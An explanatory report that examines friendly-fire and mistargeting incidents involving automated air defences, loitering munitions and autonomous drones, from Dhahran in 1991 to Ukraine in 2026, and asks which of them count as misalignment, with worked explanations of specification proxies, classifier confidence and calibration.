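Suppose that a working IFF set gets a reply from 95% of friendly aircraft and never gets one from a missile. Silence then comes from 5% of friends and 100% of missiles, so it should multiply the odds that the object is a missile by 20. If the set is broken and shows no replies at all, silence is equally likely from a friend or a missile and should leave the odds unchanged. A crew who wrongly think that their set works will therefore overstate the odds of a missile twentyfold, even if the rest of their reasoning is sound. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado faced a similar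 problem, though the fault was probably in the aircraft.

Other sources of information were also weak. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shooting. The radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar. A crew that knew the night's flying programme well might have guessed that the approaching objects were their own jets, but the Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group and had taken no part in planning that day's air strikes. When commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to hunt for drones and missiles, the ship's captain was surprised enough to call the chain of command.

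The Navy's investigators blamed the captain most. They called the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) also reports that they criticised people throughout the chain of command for relying too much on the ship's technology. They thought the strike group's admiral should have stopped the second shot. An officer overseeing the battle gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. During that time, somebody in the air radioed, "Stop shooting at us." Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded U.S. naval forces in Europe and Africa, admitted that he had misjudged the risks that had built up in the strike group.

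It isn't clear whether the captain lost the command as a punishment. The Air Force Times reports that the Navy relieved the captain in January 2025. The Washington Times (2025) describes this as the end of a standard two-year tour, but notes that the redacted report doesn't specify whether the Navy dismissed the captain for cause.

The finding against the captain is compatible with the faults in the equipment. Investigators thought that sailors across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shooting despite them. But a senior officer told reporters that the IFF problem had turned up on other ships, so better discipline aboard the Gettysburg would not have removed it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's press summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), does not mention the equipment and attributes the shooting to too little joint training,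 cohesion and "forceful backup", the Navy's term for subordinates speaking up when they see a mistake.

The accident combined faulty inputs with poor oversight. It is hard to judge whether a bad rule was also involved, because the report on the Gettysburg was the most heavily redacted of the four that the Navy released that day. It is unclear from the public accounts how much software, rather than sailors, was responsible for classifying the jets as missiles.

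### Dhahran: a rounding error that grew

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery was there to stop it but never fired. In a 1992 report, the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, traced the failure to a software problem. The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004) quotes the report at length.

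After Patriot's radar first detects an object, the computer predicts where that object should be a moment later and searches only a small window around that position, called the range gate. If an object appears in the window, the computer tracks it. If the window is empty, the computer treats the first detection as a false alarm. The prediction depends on the object's speed and the time, so an error in the time puts the window in the wrong place.

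The computer counted time in tenths of a second from the moment it started up. To turn this count into seconds, it multiplied by 1/10. In binary, 1/10 is an endlessly repeating fraction, 0.000110011001100…, just as 1/3 is in decimal. The computer kept the first 23 binary places and dropped the rest, so it was really multiplying by

838,860 / 8,388,608 ≈ 0.0999999046.

The difference from 0.1 is about 0.000000095, which means that the clock lost that many seconds with every tenth of a second that passed. There are 36,000 tenths of a second in an hour and 3,600,000 in 100 hours. After 100 hours the clock was therefore slow by

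3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

A third of a second is a long time when the target is a ballistic missile. The General Accounting Office calculated how far the error would move the range gate:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The distances assume that the Scud is moving at about 2,000 metres per second. At Dhahran the battery had been running for more than 100 hours, so the radar was searching for the missile over half a kilometre from its actual position.

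Programmers had earlier added a more accurate time conversion to some parts of the software but not others. Tracking depends on the interval between two clock readings, and the computer was in effect subtracting a slow time from an accurate one, which left the whole accumulated error in the result. If the clock had been slow everywhere in the program, the errors in the two readings would have been nearly equal and mostly cancelled, doing little harm.

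The Army knew about the problem two weeks before the attack. Israeli data showed that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours of running. Officials calculated that the system would lose a Scud once the shift reached 50%. The error grows in proportion to running time, so that would happen after about 20 hours. Restarting the computer would have reset the error to zero. The Army warned crews about very long running times but did not say how long was too long. *Machine Failing* explains that the specialists doubted anyone would leave a battery on for days. Corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

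Patriot had begun as an anti-aircraft weapon, and its designers had not expected it to run for days on end or to face Scuds. Dhahran resembles 2003 in this respect, because the Army again used the system in a different kind of war from the one it had planned for. The failure at Dhahran, however, was an arithmetic error. The computer was searching for the right missile, and its criteria for recognising a Scud were not at fault. Storing 1/10 differently would have fixed the error without anyone having to reconsider what the system was for.

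### Guns that hit the wrong thing

On the same day as the Dhahran attack, an automatic gun on the American frigate Jarrett hit the American battleship USS Missouri. Iraq had fired two anti-ship missiles towards the Missouri, which released chaff, clouds of metal strips that confuse a missile's radar. The Jarrett was a few miles away with its close-in gun, a Phalanx, switched to automatic. The gun fired a burst, and four rounds struck the Missouri without doing serious damage.

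Nobody disputes that the rounds came from the Jarrett or that the shooting was an accident. Officially, the ship's Phalanx gun detected the Missouri's chaff and targeted it. Sceptics object that the ships were more than two miles apart and that Phalanx would not normally treat chaff as a threat, because chaff drifts slowly. They suspect that a sailor fired the gun by hand, but there is no evidence for this.

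If the official version is right, the Jarrett accident is a specification failure, like the Tornado's. The gun's criteria were supposed to pick out incoming missiles, but a cloud of friendly chaff also satisfied them. The gun also had no rule to account for a battleship beyond the target, which any sailor would have considered before shooting. If a sailor fired the gun by hand, the criteria did not cause the accident.

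The second Phalanx accident happened in peacetime, in June 1996. A U.S. Navy A-6 was towing a practice target for ships in the Pacific, west of Hawaii, when the Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot the aircraft down. Both crew members ejected and survived. It is unclear from accounts whether the gun locked on to the aircraft from the start or first found the target and then followed the tow cable up to the aircraft. The inquiry concluded that the destroyer's gunnery officer had ordered the gun to fire too early, while the A-6 was still inside the gun's engagement zone.

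The officer's timing is the better explanation, however the gun came to target the aircraft. Phalanx could not distinguish a tow plane from a towed target. Its operators knew this, so the procedure was to wait until the aircraft had gone. Because they had planned around the limitation, this is a weaker example of misspecification than the Tornado case, where the crew did not know that a landing jet could match the criteria. But the safeguard depended on one officer's timing, and the gun could not detect a mistake.

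A worse accident occurred on 12 October 2007, during an exercise at South Africa's Lohatla army training area. A twin-barrelled 35 mm anti-aircraft cannon swung round and fired into the soldiers near it, killing nine and wounding more than a dozen. A computer could aim the gun, and some early reports described a robot cannon running wild. One engineer who had worked on South African air-defence guns doubted that a purely mechanical fault could explain the accident and remembered seeing a gun go out of control during trials in the 1990s.

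The official inquiry nevertheless blamed a mechanical failure that nobody had detected beforehand. The engineer's memory is a reason to take a software fault seriously, but it concerns other trials more than ten years earlier and isn't evidence about what happened to this gun. The dispute is less important here because neither a broken part nor a software fault that sent the barrels the wrong way would mean that the gun had identified the soldiers as a target. The accident comes up in discussions of autonomous weapons mostly because of the early headlines.

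### The American jets lost in 2026

Lohatla is a reason for caution in judging two more recent incidents. On 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters. All six crew members ejected safely. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which many readers took to mean missile batteries on the ground. New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) said the general consensus was to suspect a Patriot, and drew conclusions about AI while acknowledging that the cause might never become public.

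In the most specific report, however, three people familiar with the first official accounts told The Wall Street Journal that a single piloted Kuwaiti fighter, an F/A-18, had shot down all three jets. TWZ (2026) could not confirm this but found it plausible because every crew member survived, which would have been less likely if large ground-launched missiles had hit the jets. If the report is right, a pilot made the mistake and no automatic ground defence was involved. There is still no public explanation. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, lists the three jets only as destroyed by friendly fire over Kuwait.

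Even less is known about the F-16 that went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. Central Command attributes the loss to "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. The pilot ejected and is in good condition. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that an American official confirmed U.S. forces had fired on the jet, but *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026) notes that it is unclear whether anything hit it. The investigation is still going on. The phrase "incorrect targeting" doesn't show whether automation was involved either, because the Pentagon now uses it for all friendly fire.

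### Which of these accidents were misalignment?

The causes fall into four groups: wrong criteria, faulty inputs, ordinary defects and human error. Wrong criteria are specification failures. Faulty inputs and ordinary defects, such as a broken part or a miscalculation, prevent a system from achieving the right goal. Human error includes both failures of oversight and bad orders.

| Accident | Main cause | Other contributors | Misalignment? |
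|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Human error | Poor displays, perhaps a reassigned track number | No |
| Dhahran, 1991 | Ordinary defect | Far longer running than the designers expected | No |
| Jarrett and Missouri, 1991 | Wrong criteria, or human error if a sailor fired by hand | A friendly ship near the line of fire | Probably, if the official version is right |
| Yūgiri, 1996 | Human error | A gun that could not tell a tow plane from a target | No, or only marginally |
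| Lohatla, 2007 | Ordinary defect, according to the inquiry | Some suspicion of software | No |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Faulty inputs and human error | Little time with the strike group | None established |
| F-15Es and F-16, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The Vincennes, Dhahran and Lohatla accidents were not cases of misalignment, although they killed 327 people, compared with three in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. The number of deaths is therefore a poor guide to what an accident can reveal about misaligned AI. The Tornado shootdown killed two airmen, but it is the clearest case of a defence that worked as designed and attacked something its designers wanted it to spare. As far as anyone knows, none of the accidents was caused by goal misgeneralisation, since there is no sign that any of these systems had learned its targeting behaviour from data.

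The table may undercount cases of wrong criteria. Investigators can find a sheared part or a dead transponder, and they can trace a broken procedure to the person who broke it. A bad rule leaves no such evidence, because the software met its requirements. *Machine Failing* adds that military boards of inquiry, usually staffed by operators, tend not to examine how a system was designed. The British board in the Tornado case did examine the missile criteria, however.

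## What have loitering munitions and self-targeting drones done in combat?

The boards that investigated the Patriot and Gettysburg shootdowns could question the crews and examine the equipment. Investigators can rarely do both for loitering munitions and self-targeting drones, which usually destroy themselves in enemy territory. This leaves the side that launched the weapon unable to inspect the result and the other side unable to question the people who launched it. Accounts of these attacks therefore depend on wreckage, official statements and manufacturers' claims.

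### The Harpy and its radar signal

Israel Aerospace Industries developed the Harpy in the 1980s to destroy air-defence radars. According to an article from The Verge reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a crew launches the Harpy from the ground towards a chosen area, where it can circle for up to nine hours. It searches for radar emissions and dives onto any air-defence radar it finds. Radar crews often switch off their sets to avoid attack, but the long flight time lets the Harpy wait until they switch them on again. The Harpy is an autonomous weapon because no person picks the particular radar it attacks, though it needs no machine learning.

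The Harpy's designers wanted it to destroy enemy air defences, and they used radar emissions as a proxy for them. The International Committee of the Red Cross calls such a proxy a "target profile", or a "generalized approximation of a type of target". Radar emissions distinguish air defences from civilians fairly well. Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst of drone warfare, told The Verge that a child walking down the street won't have a high-powered radar in a backpack.

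But a radar emission doesn't indicate who owns the radar or who is standing next to it. The F-16 pilot who damaged a Patriot radar in 2003 knew that a radar was there but guessed wrongly whose it was. Storing the signals of friendly radars would help only if the two sides used different equipment, which they did not always do in Libya's civil war. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo, found American-designed Hawk air-defence missiles on both sides and listed a Harpy among the weapons that reached one side.

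*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the predictable behaviour of weapons like the Harpy with learned targeting, which can fail in unfamiliar surroundings. The Harpy would dive on a friendly radar as reliably as on an enemy one. Because the crew can predict this, they can compensate by launching it only where they are confident that every active radar belongs to the enemy, which makes the choice of area part of the target definition.

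### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In 2021 several news outlets suggested that autonomous robots might have hunted people for the first time. They relied on a passage in the UN panel's report about the fighting in Libya in 2020, when forces of the Government of National Accord, supported by Turkey, broke out of Tripoli and pursued fighters loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems" such as the Kargu-2 had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating fighters. It said these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

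The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives into its target, steered by an operator or by its own machine vision. STM, the manufacturer, advertises onboard machine learning for use against targets such as vehicles and people. The drone could therefore probably do what the headlines suggested, but the panel did not establish that it had. The remark about the data link describes how the weapons were programmed, not a particular attack. The panel gave no date, place or victim for any attack by a Kargu-2 acting on its own, and its use of the word "or" leaves open the possibility that piloted drones made all the attacks. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal analysis from West Point, calls the episode only a "possible use" of such weapons.

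Some of the supporting details are weaker than they look. The Verge reported that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" from the drones, but the panel used this phrase about those forces' Pantsir air-defence systems. The Verge also dated the offensive to March 2020, when Libya's prime minister announced it, but the panel first identified the delivery of Kargu-2s on 27 May, so any attacks by them may have come later than March.

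Kallenborn thought the panel's wording "heavily implies" that the drones had used machine learning in the attack. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, was more sceptical, and his reading is closer to the panel's text. He accepted that the Kargu-2 could operate autonomously but said that we don't necessarily know whether it did. He added that howitzers and long-range missiles were also used in the battle, which makes it hard to attribute a death to any one weapon.

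TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes a Turkish defence official, İsmail Demir, who denied that the Kargu-2 had attacked autonomously. He said Turkey's forces had a clear procedure for giving the final order, but that doesn't show what a particular crew did in Libya. TurDef adds that the allegations came from people whose names were kept confidential. This is partly true. For this part of its report, the panel relied on confidential military contacts, but also on social media commentary, UN reporting and published research. Turkey was also one of three governments the panel criticised for not properly answering its questions about arms shipments.

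The episode is weak evidence that the Kargu-2s attacked on their own. Even if they did, it is not evidence of misalignment, because the panel did not report that they hit anything their operators wanted to spare.

### Ten drones near Bakhmut

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the owner of a Ukrainian drone company, told New Scientist that his drones had killed Russian soldiers two years earlier with no human direction. Ten quadcopters flew to a part of the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in what he called "Terminator mode", in which their software searched for targets and attacked them. Niles quotes him in *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." The drones had no video or other link to their operators. The company later sent piloted drones to the area, and they found two dead soldiers and a destroyed truck.

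This evidence is thin, because the bodies lay on an active front, where something else could have killed the soldiers, and it is unclear what the rest of the ten drones hit. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that Kokhanovskyy is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones and wants Ukraine to change its rules, which prohibit fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack. He therefore has a commercial reason to advertise what his drones can do, though the same rules gave him a reason to keep quiet. The Ukrainian military did not answer New Scientist's questions, and Gerald Mako, in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), thinks Kyiv is unlikely ever to confirm the test.

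If Kokhanovskyy's account is right, the target was anything the software recognised inside a chosen area. As with the Harpy, the crew separated enemies from everyone else mainly by choosing the area. Being there was a proxy for being a Russian soldier whom Ukraine could lawfully attack, but a lost Ukrainian patrol or a Russian trying to surrender would also have fit the target definition. Kokhanovskyy did not mention any such death, but without video he might not know of one.

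His company has not repeated the test. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports that one academic concluded the attack must have shown that drones are more effective with a human in the loop, but Ukraine's rules would explain the lack of a second test equally well. Ukraine is still interested in systems that select targets independently. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the country's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said its forces were testing such systems in Russian-annexed Crimea. As of August 2026, no deaths from those tests had been reported.

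### The drone that hit a wall in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, about six small Russian drones flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. They were Molniyas, mass-produced fixed-wing aircraft that look rather like model aeroplanes. One failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

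In August The New York Times published the conclusions of Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators who had examined wreckage from this and other attacks on the city. They believe operators programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station, where its software would pick the exact point to hit. ZN.UA's *Повністю автономний дрон-вбивця випробувано в Україні* says the point was probably a propane tank. Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at the think tank CSIS, called the attack the first documented case in which a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting had killed civilians, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports a broader claim by experts, who believe these were the first deaths of any kind that Russia had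 inflicted without a human in the loop.

Ukrainian commanders first suspected autonomy because the drones had no antennas but did carry small Nvidia computers. Each piece of evidence supports a different part of their conclusion:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No antennas and no radio signals | Nobody was steering the drones by radio | They might have been flying to fixed coordinates |
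| A camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer | The drones could analyse images on board | The images might have been only for navigation |
| Stored pictures of the terrain | The drones could find their way by comparing the ground with the pictures | How they picked the final target |
| Categories of objects in the code, including propane tanks | The software could recognise things to attack | Whether it had found one before the crash |

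The computer alone proves little. It is a civilian product that costs a few hundred dollars, and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Ukrainian intelligence found the same model in a Russian cruise missile. The object categories are much stronger evidence, because a drone that only flies to fixed coordinates does not need a list of targets. dev.ua's *Autonomous Russian AI drone with NVIDIA chip killed three civilians in Zaporizhia* describes the categories as templates of targets that the software had learned to recognise.

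It is less clear which drone the categories came from. Meduza reports that the computer "in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia" was unencrypted, so experts could read it. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) says that the computers came from drones that had not exploded, which would exclude the one that killed three people. Tom's Hardware mentions computers both from this attack and from intact test drones. All three could be right if investigators recovered a readable computer from another drone in the group. The fatal drone probably carried the same software, but that is an inference from the others in the group. The New York Times reporters saw two other drones that had failed to detonate, and their article does not show the wreckage of the fatal one.

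These reports all draw on the same New York Times investigation, so they don't independently confirm one another. None includes a log from the fatal flight. If the drone hit the wall before its software had found a propane tank, it was flying autonomously but had not yet selected a target.

"Fully autonomous" may also be too strong. Both sides have long used software for what dev.ua calls the "last mile", when a pilot has already chosen the target and the drone completes the attack after losing its signal. In Zaporizhzhia, the operators reportedly chose a petrol station and let the software choose what to hit there. The American directive would treat a particular tank formation as a target selected by a person, and one could argue that the propane tanks at a particular petrol station are similar. But if the software would have attacked a propane tank it detected on the way, the operators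 had not really confined it to the station.

### What went wrong in Zaporizhzhia

People chose to attack a petrol station in a city, and the software had no part in that decision. In the opinion piece *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". This is true of the three people who died, but the operators also chose the place, so the description understates the human role. Sending a weapon to a civilian site is misuse, and a drone that followed instructions better would only have carried out the plan more reliably.

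The collision was a navigation failure. The operators wanted the drone to reach the petrol station, but it hit a building on the way. In the terms used for the port incident, it failed to achieve the goal it was given, however bad that goal was. A human pilot could have made the same mistake. Better navigation might not have saved anyone, though, because an explosion among propane tanks could also have killed people.

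The investigators described terrain images and categories of objects to attack, but they reported nothing in the software about bystanders. If the software did not check for bystanders, people near the target would not have affected the drone's behaviour. That omission would be a specification failure if the operators had wanted to spare bystanders, but there is no sign that they did, and they had sent an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city. The drone was therefore probably not misaligned with its operators, and closer alignment with them would not have protected the people sheltering by the wall.

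### A list of friends

A more recent case concerns software development, not combat. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported that it had blocked a small group of Russian freelancers who were using Claude to write software for a swarm of explosive drones. According to The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026), the onboard model could select targets, including from a category called "person", and order a detonation with no human involved. The developers trained a classifier on captured battlefield footage from Ukraine to sort targets into "friendly" and "enemy", with Russian systems listed as friendly.

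Unlike the software reported from Zaporizhzhia, this design included a definition of what to spare. But it used "Russian equipment" as a proxy for "our side", so it could classify Ukrainian soldiers in a captured Russian vehicle as friendly and Russian soldiers in a captured Ukrainian one as enemies. A list of equipment is even less help with people on foot, and it is unclear how the developers meant to tell which of them were friendly.

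The group claimed to have funding from the Russian defence ministry and other state bodies, but Anthropic could not verify this. It is therefore uncertain how close the software was to military use.

### Why it is hard to prove what chose the target

Wreckage can show what a drone was able to do, but usually not which mode it was in. Kallenborn told The Verge that "the Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually." A missing antenna rules out radio control, but finding one doesn't show that an operator controlled the attack, since the operator could have switched the drone to autonomous mode or lost contact with it beforehand.

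The best evidence also tends to come from drones that didn't work, because a successful attack usually destroys the onboard computer, while a dud may leave one that can be read. Investigators therefore know more about what was loaded into failed drones than about what happened during successful attacks.

Video of a drone hitting a truck doesn't show whether a pilot or a program picked the truck. Kokhanovskyy says his drones have no link to their operators, in which case the operators receive no footage. Mako points out in Small Wars Journal that such weapons may leave no operator logs or video feeds, which makes violations of the laws of war harder to verify and easier to deny.

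The same problem could hide mistakes from the side that launched the drone. If a drone with no link attacked a decoy or one of its own side's soldiers, the launch crew would know only that the drone had not come back, just as they would expect after a successful attack. Anyone who found the soldier's body might blame artillery or an enemy drone. A low number of confirmed errors would therefore be weak evidence that these drones rarely make them.

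Manufacturers and governments know more, but have reasons to exaggerate or deny autonomy. STM advertised that the Kargu-2 could recognise people, and a Turkish official then denied that it attacked autonomously. Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that the Russian Lancet, a loitering munition widely used in Ukraine, "reportedly" has autonomous targeting. Ukrainian officials have an interest in publicising a Russian drone that killed civilians on its own, though they let reporters photograph the hardware in two others.

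Repetition can also make a claim look better supported than it is. In June 2026 Small Wars Journal wrote, with the caveat "if true", that a manufacturer had "confirmed" the killings near Bakhmut, although the manufacturer was the source of the claim. By November Castellanos-Jankiewicz was describing the deaths as fact, still relying on Kokhanovskyy's account.

A record made during the flight could settle most of these disputes if it included the crew's settings at launch, the state of the data link and when the software detected each object. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia were lucky that the recovered computers were unencrypted. If Russia starts encrypting them, investigators may not be able to tell what a drone was programmed to find, even if they recover it intact.

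## Why do target-recognition systems pick the wrong object?

The software that investigators found in the Zaporizhzhia drones had reportedly learned to recognise propane tanks from examples. Patriot's engineers wrote down how an anti-radiation missile appears on radar, so the British board of inquiry could examine their criteria and judge them too broad. A learned recogniser's criteria are millions of numbers that nobody chose individually, and people often discover what the system has learned only when it makes a mistake.

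### From pixels to a label

The recogniser receives a digital image as a grid of numbers that describe the colour of each pixel. A neural network multiplies and adds these numbers in many layers. Early layers tend to respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later ones to combinations of them, such as a wheel or a gun barrel. The last layer produces a score for each category the network was trained on. During training, engineers feed in labelled images, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network so that the correct category gets the highest score.

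A common formula, called softmax, turns the scores into confidence figures that add up to 100%. If zᵢ is the score for category i, the confidence in that category is

exp(zᵢ) / (the sum of exp(zⱼ) over every category j).

Suppose a drone's software can label an object only as a truck, tank or bus, and it scores an image 4 for truck, 1 for tank and 1 for bus. Raising e to each score gives about 54.6, 2.7 and 2.7, so the confidence that the image shows a truck is 54.6 / (54.6 + 2.7 + 2.7), or 91%.

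Now the camera passes over a haystack, and the scores are 1, −2 and −2. The haystack looks only slightly like a truck, but it looks even less like a tank or a bus. The system therefore labels it a truck, with a confidence of 2.72 / (2.72 + 0.14 + 0.14), which is 91% again. The confidence is high because the formula measures how far the best category is ahead of the others, not how well the image fits that category.

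Engineers can add a "none of these" category, or score each category separately. Both help, but the network still has to learn from examples of things that aren't trucks, and engineers can't collect pictures of all of them.

### Shortcuts and unfamiliar conditions

Training favours any pattern that separates the categories in the training pictures, even one that has nothing to do with the object. Researchers call such a pattern a shortcut. If every picture of a missile launcher shows it parked on a concrete pad, the pad identifies launchers as well as their shape does and may be easier to learn. Testing on more pictures from the same collection won't expose the shortcut, because those launchers are on pads too. In the field, the recogniser might miss a launcher among trees and report one on an empty pad.

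A shortcut is a proxy, like the steep descent in Patriot's missile criteria, except that no engineer chose it and no document mentions it.

A recogniser can also fail without relying on a shortcut, because the conditions are new. SCSP's *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026) describes earlier imagery tools as sensitive to weather, lighting and terrain. Training on many landscapes helps, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that if engineers then keep adjusting the model until it does well in European field tests, they may make it worse in the tropics, even though the training data included tropical scenes.

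### When 90% confidence means 25% accuracy

A recogniser is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the detections it gives 90% confidence, about 90% should be correct. Calibration is different from accuracy, because a recogniser that is right only 30% of the time is still well calibrated if it gives each detection 30% confidence.

Suppose an army checks 1,000 detections, 900 from the desert and 100 from snow, and the recogniser gave every one of them 90% confidence:

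| Conditions | Detections | Confidence | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | 900 | 90% | 828 | 92% |
| Snow | 100 | 90% | 30 | 30% |
| Together | 1,000 | 90% | 858 | 86% |

In snow the recogniser is wrong 70 times out of 100, although the combined result looks good because 86% is close to 90%. A rule that a weapon may attack only when confidence exceeds 80% would let all 70 errors through. If the recogniser had given the snow detections 30% confidence, the same rule would have blocked them all, even though the recogniser was no more accurate.

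An experimental U.S. Air Force algorithm failed much like the recogniser in the snow. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021) reports remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer. The algorithm first received data from a sensor used to look for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then data from another sensor used to look for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said that the algorithm was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but reported 90% confidence in its answers.

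These are rounded figures from a general's talk about one experiment in 2021, so they are weak evidence of how accurate such software is today. The angle and the number of missiles also changed together, so it is unclear which lowered the accuracy.

Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. Missy Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, told Defense One that an algorithm becomes brittle when too much of its data comes from one vantage point. Car companies can fix this by photographing more pedestrians and streetlights. Armed forces can't easily photograph Russian or Chinese missiles from every side, so researchers increasingly train on artificial images.

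### Project Maven in the desert, the jungle and the snow

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone footage, and it has the longest public record of any military object-recognition system. Its detections now feed the Maven Smart System, a decision-support platform that marks possible targets with yellow boxes for people to check (CSIS, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, 2026).

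Early versions of the Project Maven software labelled clouds as flying school buses in Somalia in 2017 and mistook trees for people in Afghanistan a year later, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the software assessed each frame of video separately, so the boxes it drew around objects flickered on and off. Operators soon stopped using the software.

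Later figures show how much the results depended on the place:

| Conditions | Reported success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | 70% | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Philippines | 30% or lower | Manson, in The Wire China |
| Ukraine, before retraining | 10–30% | Manson, in The Wire China |
| Tanks, various kinds of imagery (2024) | About 60%, against 84% for soldiers | The Kyiv Independent, citing Bloomberg |
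| Tanks, in snow (2024) | 30% | The Kyiv Independent, citing Bloomberg |

In the Philippines, both the objects and the green background were new to the algorithms. In Ukraine, the algorithms performed poorly in snow and could not distinguish an intact tank from one with its turret blown off. Maven's team gathered satellite images of the Russian column heading for Kyiv and had the makers retrain the algorithms, and detection rates began to recover. Retraining took time, which an army may not have in the first days of a war.

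The table combines different tests, so small differences between its rows mean little. The comparison with soldiers is also unclear. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* gives the same two percentages but describes them as scores for identifying objects, not just tanks. Neither account gives the soldiers' score in snow, where people presumably do worse too. Manson said Maven's developers had struggled to measure accuracy partly because they had no human baseline.

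A success rate for finding real objects also leaves out false alarms. *Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after it reached Ukraine. Over 100 square kilometres, that would be 1,000 false detections. If the area held 50 real tanks and Maven found 60% of them, only 30 of its 1,030 detections would be right, or about 3%. As with Patriot in 2003, the share of wrong detections depends heavily on how rare real targets are.

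Still, Maven sometimes detected what people missed. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, recounts a raid in which an algorithm found someone hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed, even though more than half of its detections at the time were wrong. In another case, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into the area of a planned drone strike. When Maven's team later ran the same video through the software, it detected the shepherd in less than a second. These are selected successes, but they show why an army might want a recogniser with a worse average score than its analysts, since the two make different mistakes.

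### People who do not want to be recognised

An enemy can deliberately look for conditions in which a target-recognition system fails. In a trial by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, a squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of a detection system to train it to recognise people. On the seventh day they tried to reach it undetected. Phil Root, a DARPA official, told Paul Scharre that all eight succeeded. *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* (Task & Purpose, 2023) retells the story from Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds*. Two Marines somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked behind a stripped fir tree that he was holding.

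The system had learned to detect people walking, and none of the Marines looked like a person walking. Any human guard would have stopped a box with someone giggling inside. But this was one trial with eight Marines, and Scharre warned in 2023 that the result was already too old to represent what AI could do. The trial is better evidence of how quickly people find a recogniser's blind spots than of how large those blind spots are now.

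Russian forces tried something similar in 2026, painting trucks with bold stripes to confuse Ukrainian drones. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas explained in Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that the paint makes a truck look unlike anything in the classifier's training data. He expected any one pattern to have a "brief shelf life", because engineers could retrain the classifier on thousands of pictures of striped trucks. An expert quoted in France 24's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) said the effect also depends on the drone's thermal cameras, since paint doesn't necessarily hide heat. There seem to be no public measurements of how many trucks the stripes have saved.

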